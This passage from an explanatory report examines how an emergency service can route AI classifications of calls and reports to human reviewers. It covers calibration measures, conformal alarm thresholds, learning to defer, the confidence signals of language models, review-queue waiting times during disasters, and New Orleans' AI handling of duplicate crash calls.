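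A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the labels it gives at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. To test this, the county takes past reports where it knows what the crew found, groups them by the model's confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. Suppose 900 labels have an average confidence of 95% and 93% of them are right, while 100 have an average confidence of 70% and 50% of them are right. The ECE is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20, or 3.8 percentage points.

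The ECE depends on where the tester sets the boundaries between groups. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies mainly on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. A label at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower is better.

Calibration is hardest to test near the county's lower limit, because threats there are rare. Among 100 reports with a real risk of 1% each, there is a 37% chance that none is a threat. If the real risk is 2%, that chance is still 13%. The county would need a thousand or more such reports with known outcomes to distinguish the two risks, and it has few, because no crew visits a report that the system files as routine.

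Good calibration is not enough to choose cases for review. If 5% of reports are life threats and a model gives every report a 5% probability, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone decide which reports to check. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found a similar problem in five small language models. The models' stated confidence looked well calibrated because it clustered near the average success rate, but it separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

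The confidence scores must also rank errors below correct labels. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ordering, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### How many cases can go through without a person?

A service that handles more cases automatically usually lets more errors through. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a model labeled about 5,000 medical case notes, and 71.5% of its labels were correct with no human check. When a verification step held back 27.7% of the cases for a person, accuracy among the rest rose to 84.4%. The held-back cases contained about 861 of the roughly 1,425 errors, leaving about 564 among the cases handled automatically.

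When a person reviews only the classifications a model is least confident about, reviewing fewer of them raises the proportion that are wrong but lowers the number of errors found. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that judge the sentiment of a text towards a named person or organisation. In one dataset, the least confident 10% of predictions had an error rate of 42%, against 13% overall, so a reviewer who read only those predictions would see about 32% of all the errors. In another, the error rates were 34% and 8%, and the reviewer would see about 44% of the errors.

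A service will often need a different threshold for each label, because labels differ in how reliable they are and how much harm an error does. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (Molek, Venable and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small language models on 77,484 tweets. The models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of relevant tweets a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The best classifier overall reached 0.894 on reports of injured or dead people but only 0.394 on requests for urgent needs. With that classifier, a service could accept many more of its casualty labels without review than of its urgent-need labels.

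### Setting a threshold to meet an error limit

Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold that keeps the rate of a chosen kind of error within a set limit. They work with any model's scores, calibrated or not. Suppose the county wants its smoke cameras to miss at most 5% of fires and has 199 past images of real fire or smoke. It sorts the images by the detector's score and sets the alarm threshold at the tenth lowest score. A new fire image's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 positions before, between or after the old scores. Ten of those positions are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

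This argument assumes that new images come from the same mix of situations as the old ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. A new camera, a foggy month or an unfamiliar landscape can break the assumption. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of past images the county might have collected, so a threshold based on an unlucky set can miss more than 5% of fires. The county needs at least 19 fire images for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. With fewer, it can stay within the limit only by raising an alarm on every image.

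In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (November 2026), Sandireddy ran two publicly available detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on 4,306 test images. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. An agency that switched from YOLOv5s to YOLOv8n but kept the threshold could therefore double its misses without noticing.

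Sandireddy then split the images at random 200 times, each time setting a conformal threshold on one half and testing it on the other. To keep misses below 5%, YOLOv8n needed a threshold of about 0.28 and YOLOv5s about 0.42. Both models met the limit on average and raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images. With a 1% limit on misses, the false alarm rate rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%.

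The 5% limit on misses amounts to a 95% detection target for all fire and smoke images together. The results by type of image were uneven:

| The image shows | Detected by YOLOv8n | Detected by YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and smoke | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Fire only | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| Smoke only | 91.8% | 91.4% |

The easier images made up for the harder ones. The detectors fell short on faint smoke, which is often the first sign of a fire and so matters most for early warning. A separate threshold for smoke could bring its detection rate up to the target, but it would also cause more false alarms. It would not catch the worst misses, some of which scored 0.00 because the detector found nothing in the image.

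Using one error limit for all cases does the most harm when dangerous cases are rare because, as with a single accuracy figure, the many harmless cases can hide the misses. If a share π of cases is dangerous and the overall error limit is α, the limit guarantees correct coverage of only 1 − α/π of the dangerous cases, or of none if that number is negative (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*).

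They tried this on records of 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom had died within two years. After an adjustment for the death rate in this group, the share of patients needing human review fell from 100% to 42.5%, and overall coverage stayed at about 91%. However, the system had cleared 39% of the patients who later died. A separate threshold for each outcome reduced that to 1.7% but sent 95.6% of all patients to review, because there were too few deaths to set a useful threshold. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports a similar problem. Coverage came close to its 90% target, but 72.7% of the predictions included both possible outcomes.

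It also matters what the limit is a percentage of. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, built a system that keeps or silences heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care monitors, or passes them to a person. They limited the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. In one set of tests with a 10% limit, the system silenced 10,138 alarms, of which 690 (6.8%) were genuine, but those 690 made up 16% of all genuine alarms. With a 5% limit, the system silenced only 2.4% of genuine alarms. A dispatch manager who hears "under 10%" should ask whether it means 10% of the calls filed as routine or 10% of the emergencies.

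Their guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent, although several can come from the same patient. Storm reports have the same problem, because ten calls about one fallen tree give the county little more information than one call does.

### Learning where the human does better

Sending a case to a person whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold doesn't account for whether that person would do better. A dispatcher who knows the area may easily understand a muffled caller who names a farm instead of an address, yet have no advantage over the model on another call where the model's confidence is also low. A method called learning to defer trains the routing software to account for the strengths of both the model and the person. Madras and co-authors introduced it in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag gave it a firmer mathematical basis in 2020. The ideal router passes a case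 to the person if the person is at least as likely as the model to be right.

Training such a router requires past cases with both the true answer and the reviewer's answer. The county can get these from its log for the reports that people reviewed. The standard version counts every error equally, so the county would have to add its own weights for misses and false alarms.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, built routers that allow for changes in a person's accuracy over a shift. When the task was naming objects in photographs, these routers raised the combined accuracy of the human and the model by about 1 to 3.5 percentage points over a standard router. The main tests used simulated experts based on the accuracy curves of three real people. Replaying those people's actual answers gave similar gains, though for one person the sample was too small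 to be sure.

Routing can also affect how accurately people classify cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that three standard methods send people a disproportionate share of whichever class is rare in the training data. On chest X-rays, with about 10% of all cases going to a person, the methods sent people 38% to 48% of the rare-class cases. This may help when the rare class is a danger, but it can also fill the queue with one kind of case. The researchers then had 226 people sort galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Participants correctly identified about 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were.

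The county's cost rule would fill the queue with harmless reports, so this result suggests more false alarms. Pesenti and colleagues also cite research on airport screening and mammography in which people tend to overlook rare targets. That research suggests more misses. It is unclear which effect would be stronger in a dispatch room.

Another option is to hide the AI's label when it is unreliable, so that it can't mislead the person. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, the error that emergency services fear most. The researchers also deliberately selected mostly wrong predictions to withhold, with an average accuracy of 10%. A working system would be worse at identifying which predictions are wrong. None of these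 studies used emergency calls, so learning to defer remains untested in dispatch.

### Uncertainty signals from language models

Suppliers of the strongest language models often don't give customers access to the model's probabilities. A service that uses such a model to label calls or messages can instead ask it for a confidence level, run the same input several times to see how often the label repeats, or compare the labels of different models.

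*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the newest commercial models' predictions fit their stated confidence better than earlier models' did. The differences between models are still large. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, the best two had Brier scores of 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

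Some recent models are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

An overconfident model can still rank its answers usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving open conjectures in geometry before trying them. The estimates were informative even on these unsolved problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, measured AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two families of models on 100 trivia questions.

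Even so, small changes in prompt wording can move a case across the confidence threshold. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for a confidence score without changing its meaning, 4% to 9% of the decisions at a 0.8 threshold flipped. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested were far less stable, and their scores from slightly different prompts barely correlated.

Agreement across samples takes more computation and is often the weaker signal. Meyer and colleagues got AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790 with three extra samples. A model that has learned something false will repeat it, and in one family all the samples agreed on four of the nine wrong answers. Repetition helps more when the service requests the model's confidence several times. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that combining several stated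 confidences usually beat relying on one.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) drew 50 samples per question and found that agreement among a model's samples was the weakest sign of a correct answer for the model whose samples agreed most. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate-level science question, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the figure may not describe current ones, but a smaller check of three Claude models found the same pattern. The smaller GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Agreement between two suppliers' models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but disagreement is still a good reason to call a person.

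These results support the county using stated confidence to rank reports, but not using the raw number as *p*. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, where they say that a signal that ranks cases well may still be too unstable to trigger an escalation at a fixed threshold. The county can correct the number using its own records. If 4% of the reports that the model scored as 98% safe were real threats, the county should treat that score as a *p* of 0.04. It has to redo this correction whenever the supplier changes the model or the county changes the prompt.

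*CrisiSense-RAG* (2026) describes a system that estimates disaster damage from text and images. Its confidence scores are generated by the language model and have no statistical basis. Until they do, the paper recommends manual review of estimates that rest on little evidence or on conflicting sources.

### Confident errors

The main objection to selecting classifications for review by low confidence is that a wrong label with high confidence looks just like a right one, so it never reaches the queue. *DamageArbiter* (2026), a paper on grading disaster damage in street-level photographs, distinguishes such overconfident errors from ambiguous ones, in which several damage grades have similar probabilities. A low-confidence rule finds only the ambiguous errors.

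The share of errors made with high confidence varies widely. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured the share of one model's errors that came with a confidence of at least 90%. It was 12% and 21% on two benchmarks and 45% on a third, where mistakes in the reference answers inflated the figure. GPT-5.6-sol did worse in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. When the evidence was buried, it gave 118 answers with at least 90% confidence, and about 22 of them were wrong. Only five answers had a confidence between 60% and 89%, and four of those were wrong. A reviewer who checked only answers below 90% would have had few to check but would have missed most of the errors.

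Lowering the county's limit does not solve this. If the model's input mentions the parent upstairs but the model still gives the call a threat probability of 0.001, the cost rule classifies the call as routine. The county needs a way to choose cases for human review that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

**Content and consequence.** The county can send a report to a person because of its content or the possible consequences of a mistake. The phrase "someone isn't answering" could trigger a review whatever the model's confidence, and so could a label that would close a child's call without sending a crew. Molek and colleagues tested a content rule on tweets. Language models checked each tweet for six details that responders need, such as the location and the number of people affected, and forwarded it if at least four were present. From 1,651 urgent requests, the best model forwarded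 97 tweets, including 16 of the 18 that met this standard, which cut the number of tweets to read by 94.1%.

That rule is good at finding messages a crew can act on, but it can miss people in danger. Of the 1,651 requests, 410 contained none of the six details, and a person trapped by rising water may well write only "please help". The test also started from categories that people had assigned, so it did not account for requests that an AI classifier would have mislabelled at that stage.

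Content triggers also fail when the transcript omits the key words or when nobody has thought of the right ones. They can also overload the reviewers. The county's two reviewers can finish 40 cases an hour and already receive 30. A trigger that flagged a tenth of the other 120 reports would add 12, bringing the total to 42. The county would have to choose a few triggers and test how many reports they flag in a storm, when half the callers may mention a tree.

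**Unfamiliar inputs.** Software can compare a new input with the training data and send it to a person if it looks too different. Disasters produce many such inputs. *HASTE* (2026), which presents a platform for mapping building damage, cites a study of 13 disasters in which models trained on past events lost accuracy on a new one. But after an unusual earthquake, almost every image may look unfamiliar, and the software would send nearly all of them to review. It would also let the tree call through without review, because a storm call about a tree would look familiar.

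Syed and Yasaei tested a related idea by adding a second score for the quality of the patient's signals. The score responded to degraded signals that barely changed the model's confidence. However, requiring a good quality score before silencing an alarm did not improve the trade-off between safety and the number of false alarms silenced. The result comes from heart monitors, and the score measured missing or damaged signals rather than unfamiliar ones. Still, it suggests that a service should check whether such a filter finds additional errors before asking reviewers to look at the cases it flags.

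**Random audits** of the reports the county would otherwise leave alone give every confident error some chance of reaching a person, including kinds of error that nobody foresaw. A 5% sample catches only about one in twenty of these errors, so the audits are mainly useful for showing how accurate the unreviewed classifications are. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system that learns only from the cases it passes to people can overestimate its accuracy on the rest, and never correct the estimate because it stops collecting the evidence it would need. Their algorithm therefore treats a confidence level as unreliable until enough reviews have shown otherwise.

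The sample has to include the most confident labels, though staff may be tempted to skip them because those labels are nearly always right. Besides the transcript, the auditor needs the recording or a call back to the resident. If auditors keep finding callers who mention chest pain in passing, the county can make chest pain a content trigger, so that finding these callers no longer depends on which calls are sampled.

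## What happens to the review queue in a disaster?

The county's two reviewers can finish 40 cases an hour and receive 30, so they have a quarter of their time to spare. Some cases still wait, because reports arrive in clusters and some reviews take much longer than three minutes. In a disaster, arrivals can climb past 40 an hour, and the queue grows for as long as they stay above that rate.

### How long does a case wait?

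The arrival rate, λ, is the number of cases that join the queue in an hour, and the service rate, μ, is the number one reviewer can finish in an hour. If *c* reviewers are on duty, their utilisation, ρ = λ/(*c*μ), is the share of the time they are busy. The county has λ = 30, μ = 20 and *c* = 2, so ρ = 0.75.

Agner Krarup Erlang, a mathematician at Copenhagen's telephone company, worked out in 1917 how likely a caller is to wait for a free operator. His formula, Erlang C, works for reviewers too. With *a* = λ/μ, the chance that a new case has to wait is

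*C* = *A* / (*A* + *B*), where *A* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) / (1 − ρ) and *B* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

The average wait is *C*/(*c*μ − λ). For the county, *a* is 1.5, *A* is 4.5 and *B* is 2.5, so *C* is 4.5/7, or 0.64. Dividing *C* by the spare capacity of 10 cases an hour gives 0.064 hours, or about 4 minutes.

| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
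| 20 | 50% | 33% | 1 minute |
| 30 | 75% | 64% | 4 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 85% | 13 minutes |
| 39 | 97.5% | 96% | 58 minutes |
| 90 | 225% | All cases wait | No average: the backlog grows by 50 cases an hour |

Going from 30 to 39 cases an hour adds 30% to the work but makes the average wait 15 times as long. Many cases take much longer than the average. At 30 cases an hour, about 43% would take more than six minutes from arrival to answer, so under the county's six-minute limit, up to 13 cases an hour would go to the supervisor even in an ordinary storm.

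### Why disasters break the formula

Erlang C describes a steady state, in which average arrival and review rates have stayed constant long enough for the average wait to settle. It also assumes that reports arrive independently and that no case leaves the queue early. When 39 cases arrive an hour and reviewers can handle 40, a queue that starts empty would take days to settle. The 58-minute wait therefore applies to a long run of such hours, and waits would probably be shorter on a single busy evening.

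At 90 cases an hour, the review queue never reaches a steady state. The caseload can reach that level without the county's reports tripling. If reports double to 300 an hour and the model's confidence drops, raising the review rate from 20% to 30%, reviewers receive 90 cases an hour.

The reports also stop being independent of one another. A gust can bring down trees across a suburb within minutes, and one fallen tree can prompt many reports. In Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*, Karl Fasold, who directs the city's 911 centre, says each car crash there brings 20 or more calls. Callers who have seen no crew after half an hour may ring again, so delays can add more calls to the queue. The storm may keep some reviewers from getting to work.

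Suppose 90 cases an hour arrive for three hours. The backlog reaches 150, and the last case to join it waits 3 hours 45 minutes. When arrivals fall back to 30 an hour, the reviewers clear only 10 old cases an hour, so they need 15 more hours to catch up. The county's timeout default would shorten this queue by sending crews before review is finished. Even if the supervisor handled 30 late cases an hour and did nothing else, at least 20 crews an hour would leave on reports that nobody had finished checking.

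These surge figures are invented, like the county's other numbers. No emergency service appears to have published how long AI classifications wait for a reviewer during a disaster.

### Which case should a reviewer take first?

When calls surge, they all pass through the same queue regardless of urgency, according to *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a fact sheet from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Alex Dizengof of Carbyne, which makes software for emergency call centres, calls this queue "blind" in Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. Someone calling about a heart attack joins at the back. A review queue can put urgent cases first, because the AI has already given each case a label and a score.

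Suppose four cases are waiting in the county. A missed threat to one person counts as 100, as before, and a missed threat to a care home with ten residents counts as 1,000.

| Case | Minutes waited | Probability of a threat | Expected harm if missed | Minutes until help is too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch across a driveway | 5 | 0.02 | 2 | 60 |
| Tree in the roof, parent not answering | 2 | 0.38 | 38 | 30 |
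| Damaged roof at a care home | 1 | 0.10 | 100 | 45 |
| Car in rising water | 3 | 0.30 | 30 | 10 |

Under **first come, first served**, the reviewer starts with the branch in the driveway. This rule is easy to explain and doesn't depend on the AI's scores, but the other three cases have to wait.

Ranking by **highest probability** puts the tree call first. It doesn't account for how many people a mistake would hurt, so the care home comes third. It also uses reviewers' time on calls that may already justify sending a crew.

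**Highest expected harm** multiplies the probability by the harm, which puts the care home first. This is the most sensible starting point for the county, but it doesn't account for time, and the car can't wait the few minutes that the care home can.

**Nearest deadline** picks the car. It works well when the reviewers can meet every deadline. In an overload it can do badly, because reviewers keep taking cases that are about to expire and finishing them too late. The county could avoid this by using deadlines only to choose among cases with high expected harm, and by sending a crew straight away when there is no time left for a review.

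All of these rules except first come, first served depend on the AI that the reviewers are supposed to be checking. If the model wrongly gives a real threat a probability of 0.02, the case goes to the back of the queue. Most cases chosen for random audits look harmless, so in a surge they would always come last. The county would then stop measuring the model's errors just when unfamiliar reports were making errors more likely.

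### Cases that wait forever

Suppose half of the 90 cases an hour are urgent. Reviewers who take urgent cases first can finish only 40 of those 45, so they never catch up and never open the other cases, a problem computer scientists call starvation.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) gives an extreme example from a simulation of social media posts. The simulated reviewers always took the kind of post with the longest queue. One kind had a head start of 5,000 rounds, and its queue stayed the longest for the rest of the 100,000 rounds. Reviewers never saw the other kind, so the system never learned that 95% of those posts were harmful. In the county, a surge of tree reports could keep reviewers from seeing a few reports of carbon monoxide from generators in the same way.

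Lykouris and Weng solved this by making some reviews mandatory. When the system has too little data on a kind of post, it puts one such post in a separate queue that reviewers must handle first. Limiting that queue to one post at a time keeps it from using up the reviewers' hours. The county could protect its random audits with the same rule.

An ageing rule raises a case's priority the longer it waits. If the county adds 2 points to the expected harm for each minute of waiting, the driveway report starts at 2 points and reaches 38 after 18 minutes, which ties it with a new tree call. After that, it goes ahead of new tree calls. Alternatively, the county could reserve every tenth review for the oldest case, which would guarantee four of these reviews an hour.

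Ageing can't increase the number of reviews. As long as 90 cases an hour arrive, 50 of them still join the backlog, and the rule only changes which ones. If the points rise too quickly, the queue turns back into first come, first served, and the car in rising water waits behind old driveway reports. Setting the rate at 2 points a minute therefore means deciding whose delay matters more, and the county should test that rate on a past storm before using it.

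### Why should thresholds move with load?

The three-hour surge keeps the reviewers busy for 18 hours, including the time to catch up. If they work in order of arrival, one unnecessary three-minute review at the start makes each of the roughly 720 cases after it wait a minute and a half longer, which adds up to 18 hours of extra waiting.

The county's cost rule should include this delay. If the surge raises the cost of a review from 1 to 3, fewer reports go to a perfect reviewer:

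| Probability of a threat | Review costs 1 | Review costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.03 | Review | File as routine |
| 0.03 to 0.40 | Review | Review |
| 0.40 to 0.80 | Review | Send a crew |

The additional misses all come from reports scored between 0.01 and 0.03. They look almost safe, like a call about a fence in which the caller mentions feeling dizzy. If 50 reports an hour fall in this range and their average risk is 2%, the county files an average of one real threat an hour without human review.

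Reports between 0.40 and 0.80 get a crew, so the change wastes trips but doesn't directly cause any misses among them. If a shortage of crews raises the weight on a needless dispatch from 5 to 15, the upper limit goes back to 0.80 and the lower limit stays at 0.03. The county should therefore adjust both weights together, because a rule that accounts for busy reviewers but not busy crews would send crews out too often.

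Two sets of simulations support using the queue's length to decide what goes to review. Saketos and colleagues had a small language model answer medical exam questions and pass some of them to an expert. When the expert worked at the slowest rate, two methods that ignored the queue kept it full in 41% to 56% of rounds. These methods fell short of the best possible policy by more than 200 times as much as the best queue-aware method did. When the expert answered at once, the queue-aware methods had no advantage.

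A staffing plan is not enough without information about the current queue. Lykouris and Weng simulated a review team that dropped from nine people to two for a fifth of the time. They compared their method, which uses the number of cases waiting, with one that used staffing levels and arrival rates but not the current queue. Their method's losses stayed close to those of an ideal plan with the same staff, while the other method's were much higher.

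Sending fewer cases to review shortens the queue but can lower accuracy. In another simulation by Saketos and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in the penalty for keeping a case waiting cut the share of cases sent to the expert from 50% to 23% and the share of correct final answers from 91% to 81%. Both research teams assumed that reviewers are always right, so the simulations probably overstate how much a real reviewer helps.

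Raising the lower limit from 0.01 to 0.03 means accepting more missed threats. The official responsible for the county's emergency response should make that choice before the storm. The official could approve two or three settings and let the shift supervisor switch between them, for example when more than ten cases are waiting. The engine could switch by itself if the supervisor is busy, but only to an approved setting. Switching back only when the queue has dropped well below ten, such as to three cases, would stop the thresholds from changing every few minutes.

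The log should show when each setting was in force. Once the queue is short again, reviewers can go back to the reports between 0.01 and 0.03, starting with the most recent, because some of those callers may still need help.

### More reviewers

Adding another reviewer helps most when the existing reviewers are close to capacity. At 39 cases an hour, a third reviewer cuts the average wait from 58 minutes to just over one minute. At 90 an hour, the county needs five reviewers to keep the average wait under five minutes and six to keep it under one. These figures assume that the added reviewers work as fast as the regular staff. If five reviewers each finished only 15 cases an hour, they would complete 75 and the backlog would still grow.

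A shared queue also shortens waits without adding reviewers. If the county gave each of its two reviewers a separate queue with 15 cases an hour, the average wait would rise from 4 minutes to 9, because one reviewer could be idle while cases waited for the other. Separate queues for medical, fire and storm cases have the same disadvantage, so the county should create them only where a specialist is clearly more accurate.

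Finding more reviewers is harder than calculating how many the county needs. Fasold estimates in Government Technology that the New Orleans centre is about 40% short of full staffing. Neighbouring counties could lend reviewers, but they may be in the path of the same storm.

### Models that learn from past reviews

Reviewers often answer the same kind of question repeatedly, and a second model can learn from their answers. Jakubik, Weber and colleagues (2023) tried this with images in *Improving the Efficiency of Human-in-the-Loop Systems*. They trained a general model on everyday objects such as cars and trucks, then introduced pictures of house numbers, handwritten digits and clothing. At first, a person labelled the unfamiliar images. The researchers trained additional models on those labels and let each one take over its own kind of image once its accuracy passed 95%.

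At the start, the person labelled 73% of all images, and the whole system was 75% accurate. After 30 rounds, the results depended on how the system chose which model or person should label an image:

| Method of choosing | Images a person labelled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model trained to assign images | 0% | 92% |
| Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far an image is from known ones | 39% | 92% |
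| ODIN, another test for unfamiliar images | 27% | 74% |

The method in the first row is the riskiest for a disaster, even though it looks best in the table. Jakubik and colleagues point out that it is poor at recognising a new kind of image until a person has labelled enough examples. After an unusual flood, it might send the new images to a model that had not been trained on anything like them. The experiment also used a simulated reviewer that never made mistakes. A model trained on real reviewers would learn their errors too, and would repeat them without referring the images to a person.

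The method suits damage photographs and routine storm reports better than reports of possible threats to life. The county would need to train the models before the storm and keep auditing a sample of their labels.

### Giving each reviewer the right cases

A router that always picks the best person for a case would soon overload its best reviewer. Filling that reviewer's quota before moving on to the next person prevents this, but can waste the best reviewer's time on simple cases. Suppose a senior reviewer has a 95% chance of being right on a simple case and 90% on a difficult one, while a new reviewer has 90% and 60%. Each can take one case. The expected number of correct answers is 1.55 if the senior reviewer takes the simple case and 1.80 if the senior reviewer takes the difficult one.

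*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that makes this calculation for a whole batch of cases. One model estimates how likely the AI is to be right on each case, and another does the same for each reviewer. A solver then searches for the best set of assignments within everyone's workload limits. A manager can change the limits for each batch without retraining the models, which matters when a reviewer goes off shift during a storm.

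They tested it on alerts about possible fraud in bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It did significantly better than the simple quota method in five of six scenarios, but in the scenario with the lowest cost for false alarms it was no better than assigning cases at random.

That gain is modest for a system that needed about 2,900 past decisions from each analyst. A county with two reviewers would have little use for it. It might help a national team that grades thousands of damage photographs, because such a team works in batches and has many members with different skills. Alves and colleagues also warn that the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and then look worse in a performance review. They suggest giving everyone some random cases so that managers can compare people fairly.

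### Merging duplicate reports

Ten reports about the same fallen tree need one decision about a crew, so merging them saves nine reviews. If a third of the county's 30 cases an hour are duplicates, merging reduces the average wait from 4 minutes to 1. In the surge, removing 30% of the cases would leave 63 an hour, still too many for two reviewers. Four reviewers could handle those 63 with an average wait of about 2 minutes.

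Merging reports can also hide an emergency. The eleventh caller may be reporting a different tree, or the same tree with a person under it. The county should therefore keep every report, link it to an incident, and send any report with new information back to a reviewer.

NTIA describes a more drastic approach for events such as a building collapse. Software finds the area that most calls come from and plays callers there a recorded message with safety and evacuation instructions, while callers from elsewhere reach a person. This would shorten the queue, but people trapped in the building would also get the recording instead of a person. NTIA gives no results for this approach.

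### New Orleans

The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs 911 in New Orleans, has used AI software from Carbyne to handle duplicate crash reports since the fall of 2023. According to the district's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the software answers a call only if all human operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash the centre already knows about. Fasold described both conditions to NTIA in 2024, though the article in Government Technology mentions only the distance.

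The AI asks whether the caller is reporting the accident at a particular location. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the call to the queue for a human. If the caller says "yes", the AI tells them that 911 knows about the crash and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information. Otherwise, they may hang up. Fox News reports that the AI can't dispatch crews, judge urgency or end a call.

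This is a simple threshold that changes with call load. Operators answer every call as long as one of them is free. When they are all busy, the centre accepts a small risk on one narrow type of call so that other callers wait less.

Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* reports more than 3,500 "events" in 90 days, or about 40 a day, at a centre that handles over a thousand emergency calls daily. Among the calls the tool handled, redundant calls fell by more than 30%, and distressed callers got an answer up to 40 seconds sooner on average. These are the supplier's own figures, and "up to" makes the last one hard to interpret.

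Fasold estimated in Government Technology that the tool saves call takers at least two hours a day. Carbyne says it saves up to 16 minutes for every six calls the AI handles, so saving two hours would require about 45 such calls a day. That is more than 30% of 40 events, unless one event can cover several calls. Fasold also told Audacy that 911 callers reach a human 90% of the time, which would leave roughly 100 calls a day for the AI and make the two-hour estimate more plausible.

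**What if there is a separate emergency nearby?** A circle with a 200-metre radius covers more than 12 hectares, which in a city can include hundreds of homes. Someone in one of them may be having a heart attack while the operators are busy with a crash outside. If the caller says "no", or just starts describing the symptoms, the call goes to the human queue. The caller would have waited for an operator anyway, so the question adds only a few seconds, provided the caller keeps their place in the queue, which is unclear.

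A wrong "yes" is more dangerous. A caller may have seen a second crash and think the AI means that one, or may answer before understanding the question. Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, raises the possibility that the AI will misunderstand people with strong accents. If it can't understand a caller at all, it passes the call to a human, which is safe. The harm comes if it mishears an answer as "yes" and the caller then hangs up. According to Audacy, the centre doesn't ring these callers back because it doesn't count their calls as abandoned.

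The district checked every call that the tool handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives, according to Fox News. If that was about 3,500 calls, the error rate could still be roughly one in 1,200, or about one error a month at 40 calls a day. An auditor also can't always tell from a recording that the caller meant a different crash.

The tool faced much worse conditions on January 1, 2025, when a driver rammed a truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street. Fasold told a reporter, in an article carried by Government Technology, that an AI agent answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a human, and that the centre recorded the attack as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds. The delay was short because the AI handed the calls over. It is unclear whether the AI or a person chose the hit-and-run label. It is also unclear why the AI answered the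 first calls about an attack if it handles only crashes that 911 already knows about, though there may have been an earlier crash nearby.

Fasold doesn't want AI to handle real emergencies because a mistake could kill someone, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). The district has tested the tool on other clusters of calls but hasn't deployed it for them, Fox News reports.

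Storm reports would be harder to handle this way than crash reports, because a single storm can cause many separate emergencies within 200 metres. Suppose a neighbour has already reported the tree that fell on the resident's roof. The AI asks the resident, "Are you calling about the fallen tree on your street?" The resident says "yes", hears that a crew knows about it and hangs up, while the parent upstairs still isn't answering. The county's version would have to ask whether everyone is safe before ending any call, and pass the call to a person unless the answer is a clear "yes".

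## How is the intervention rate measured?

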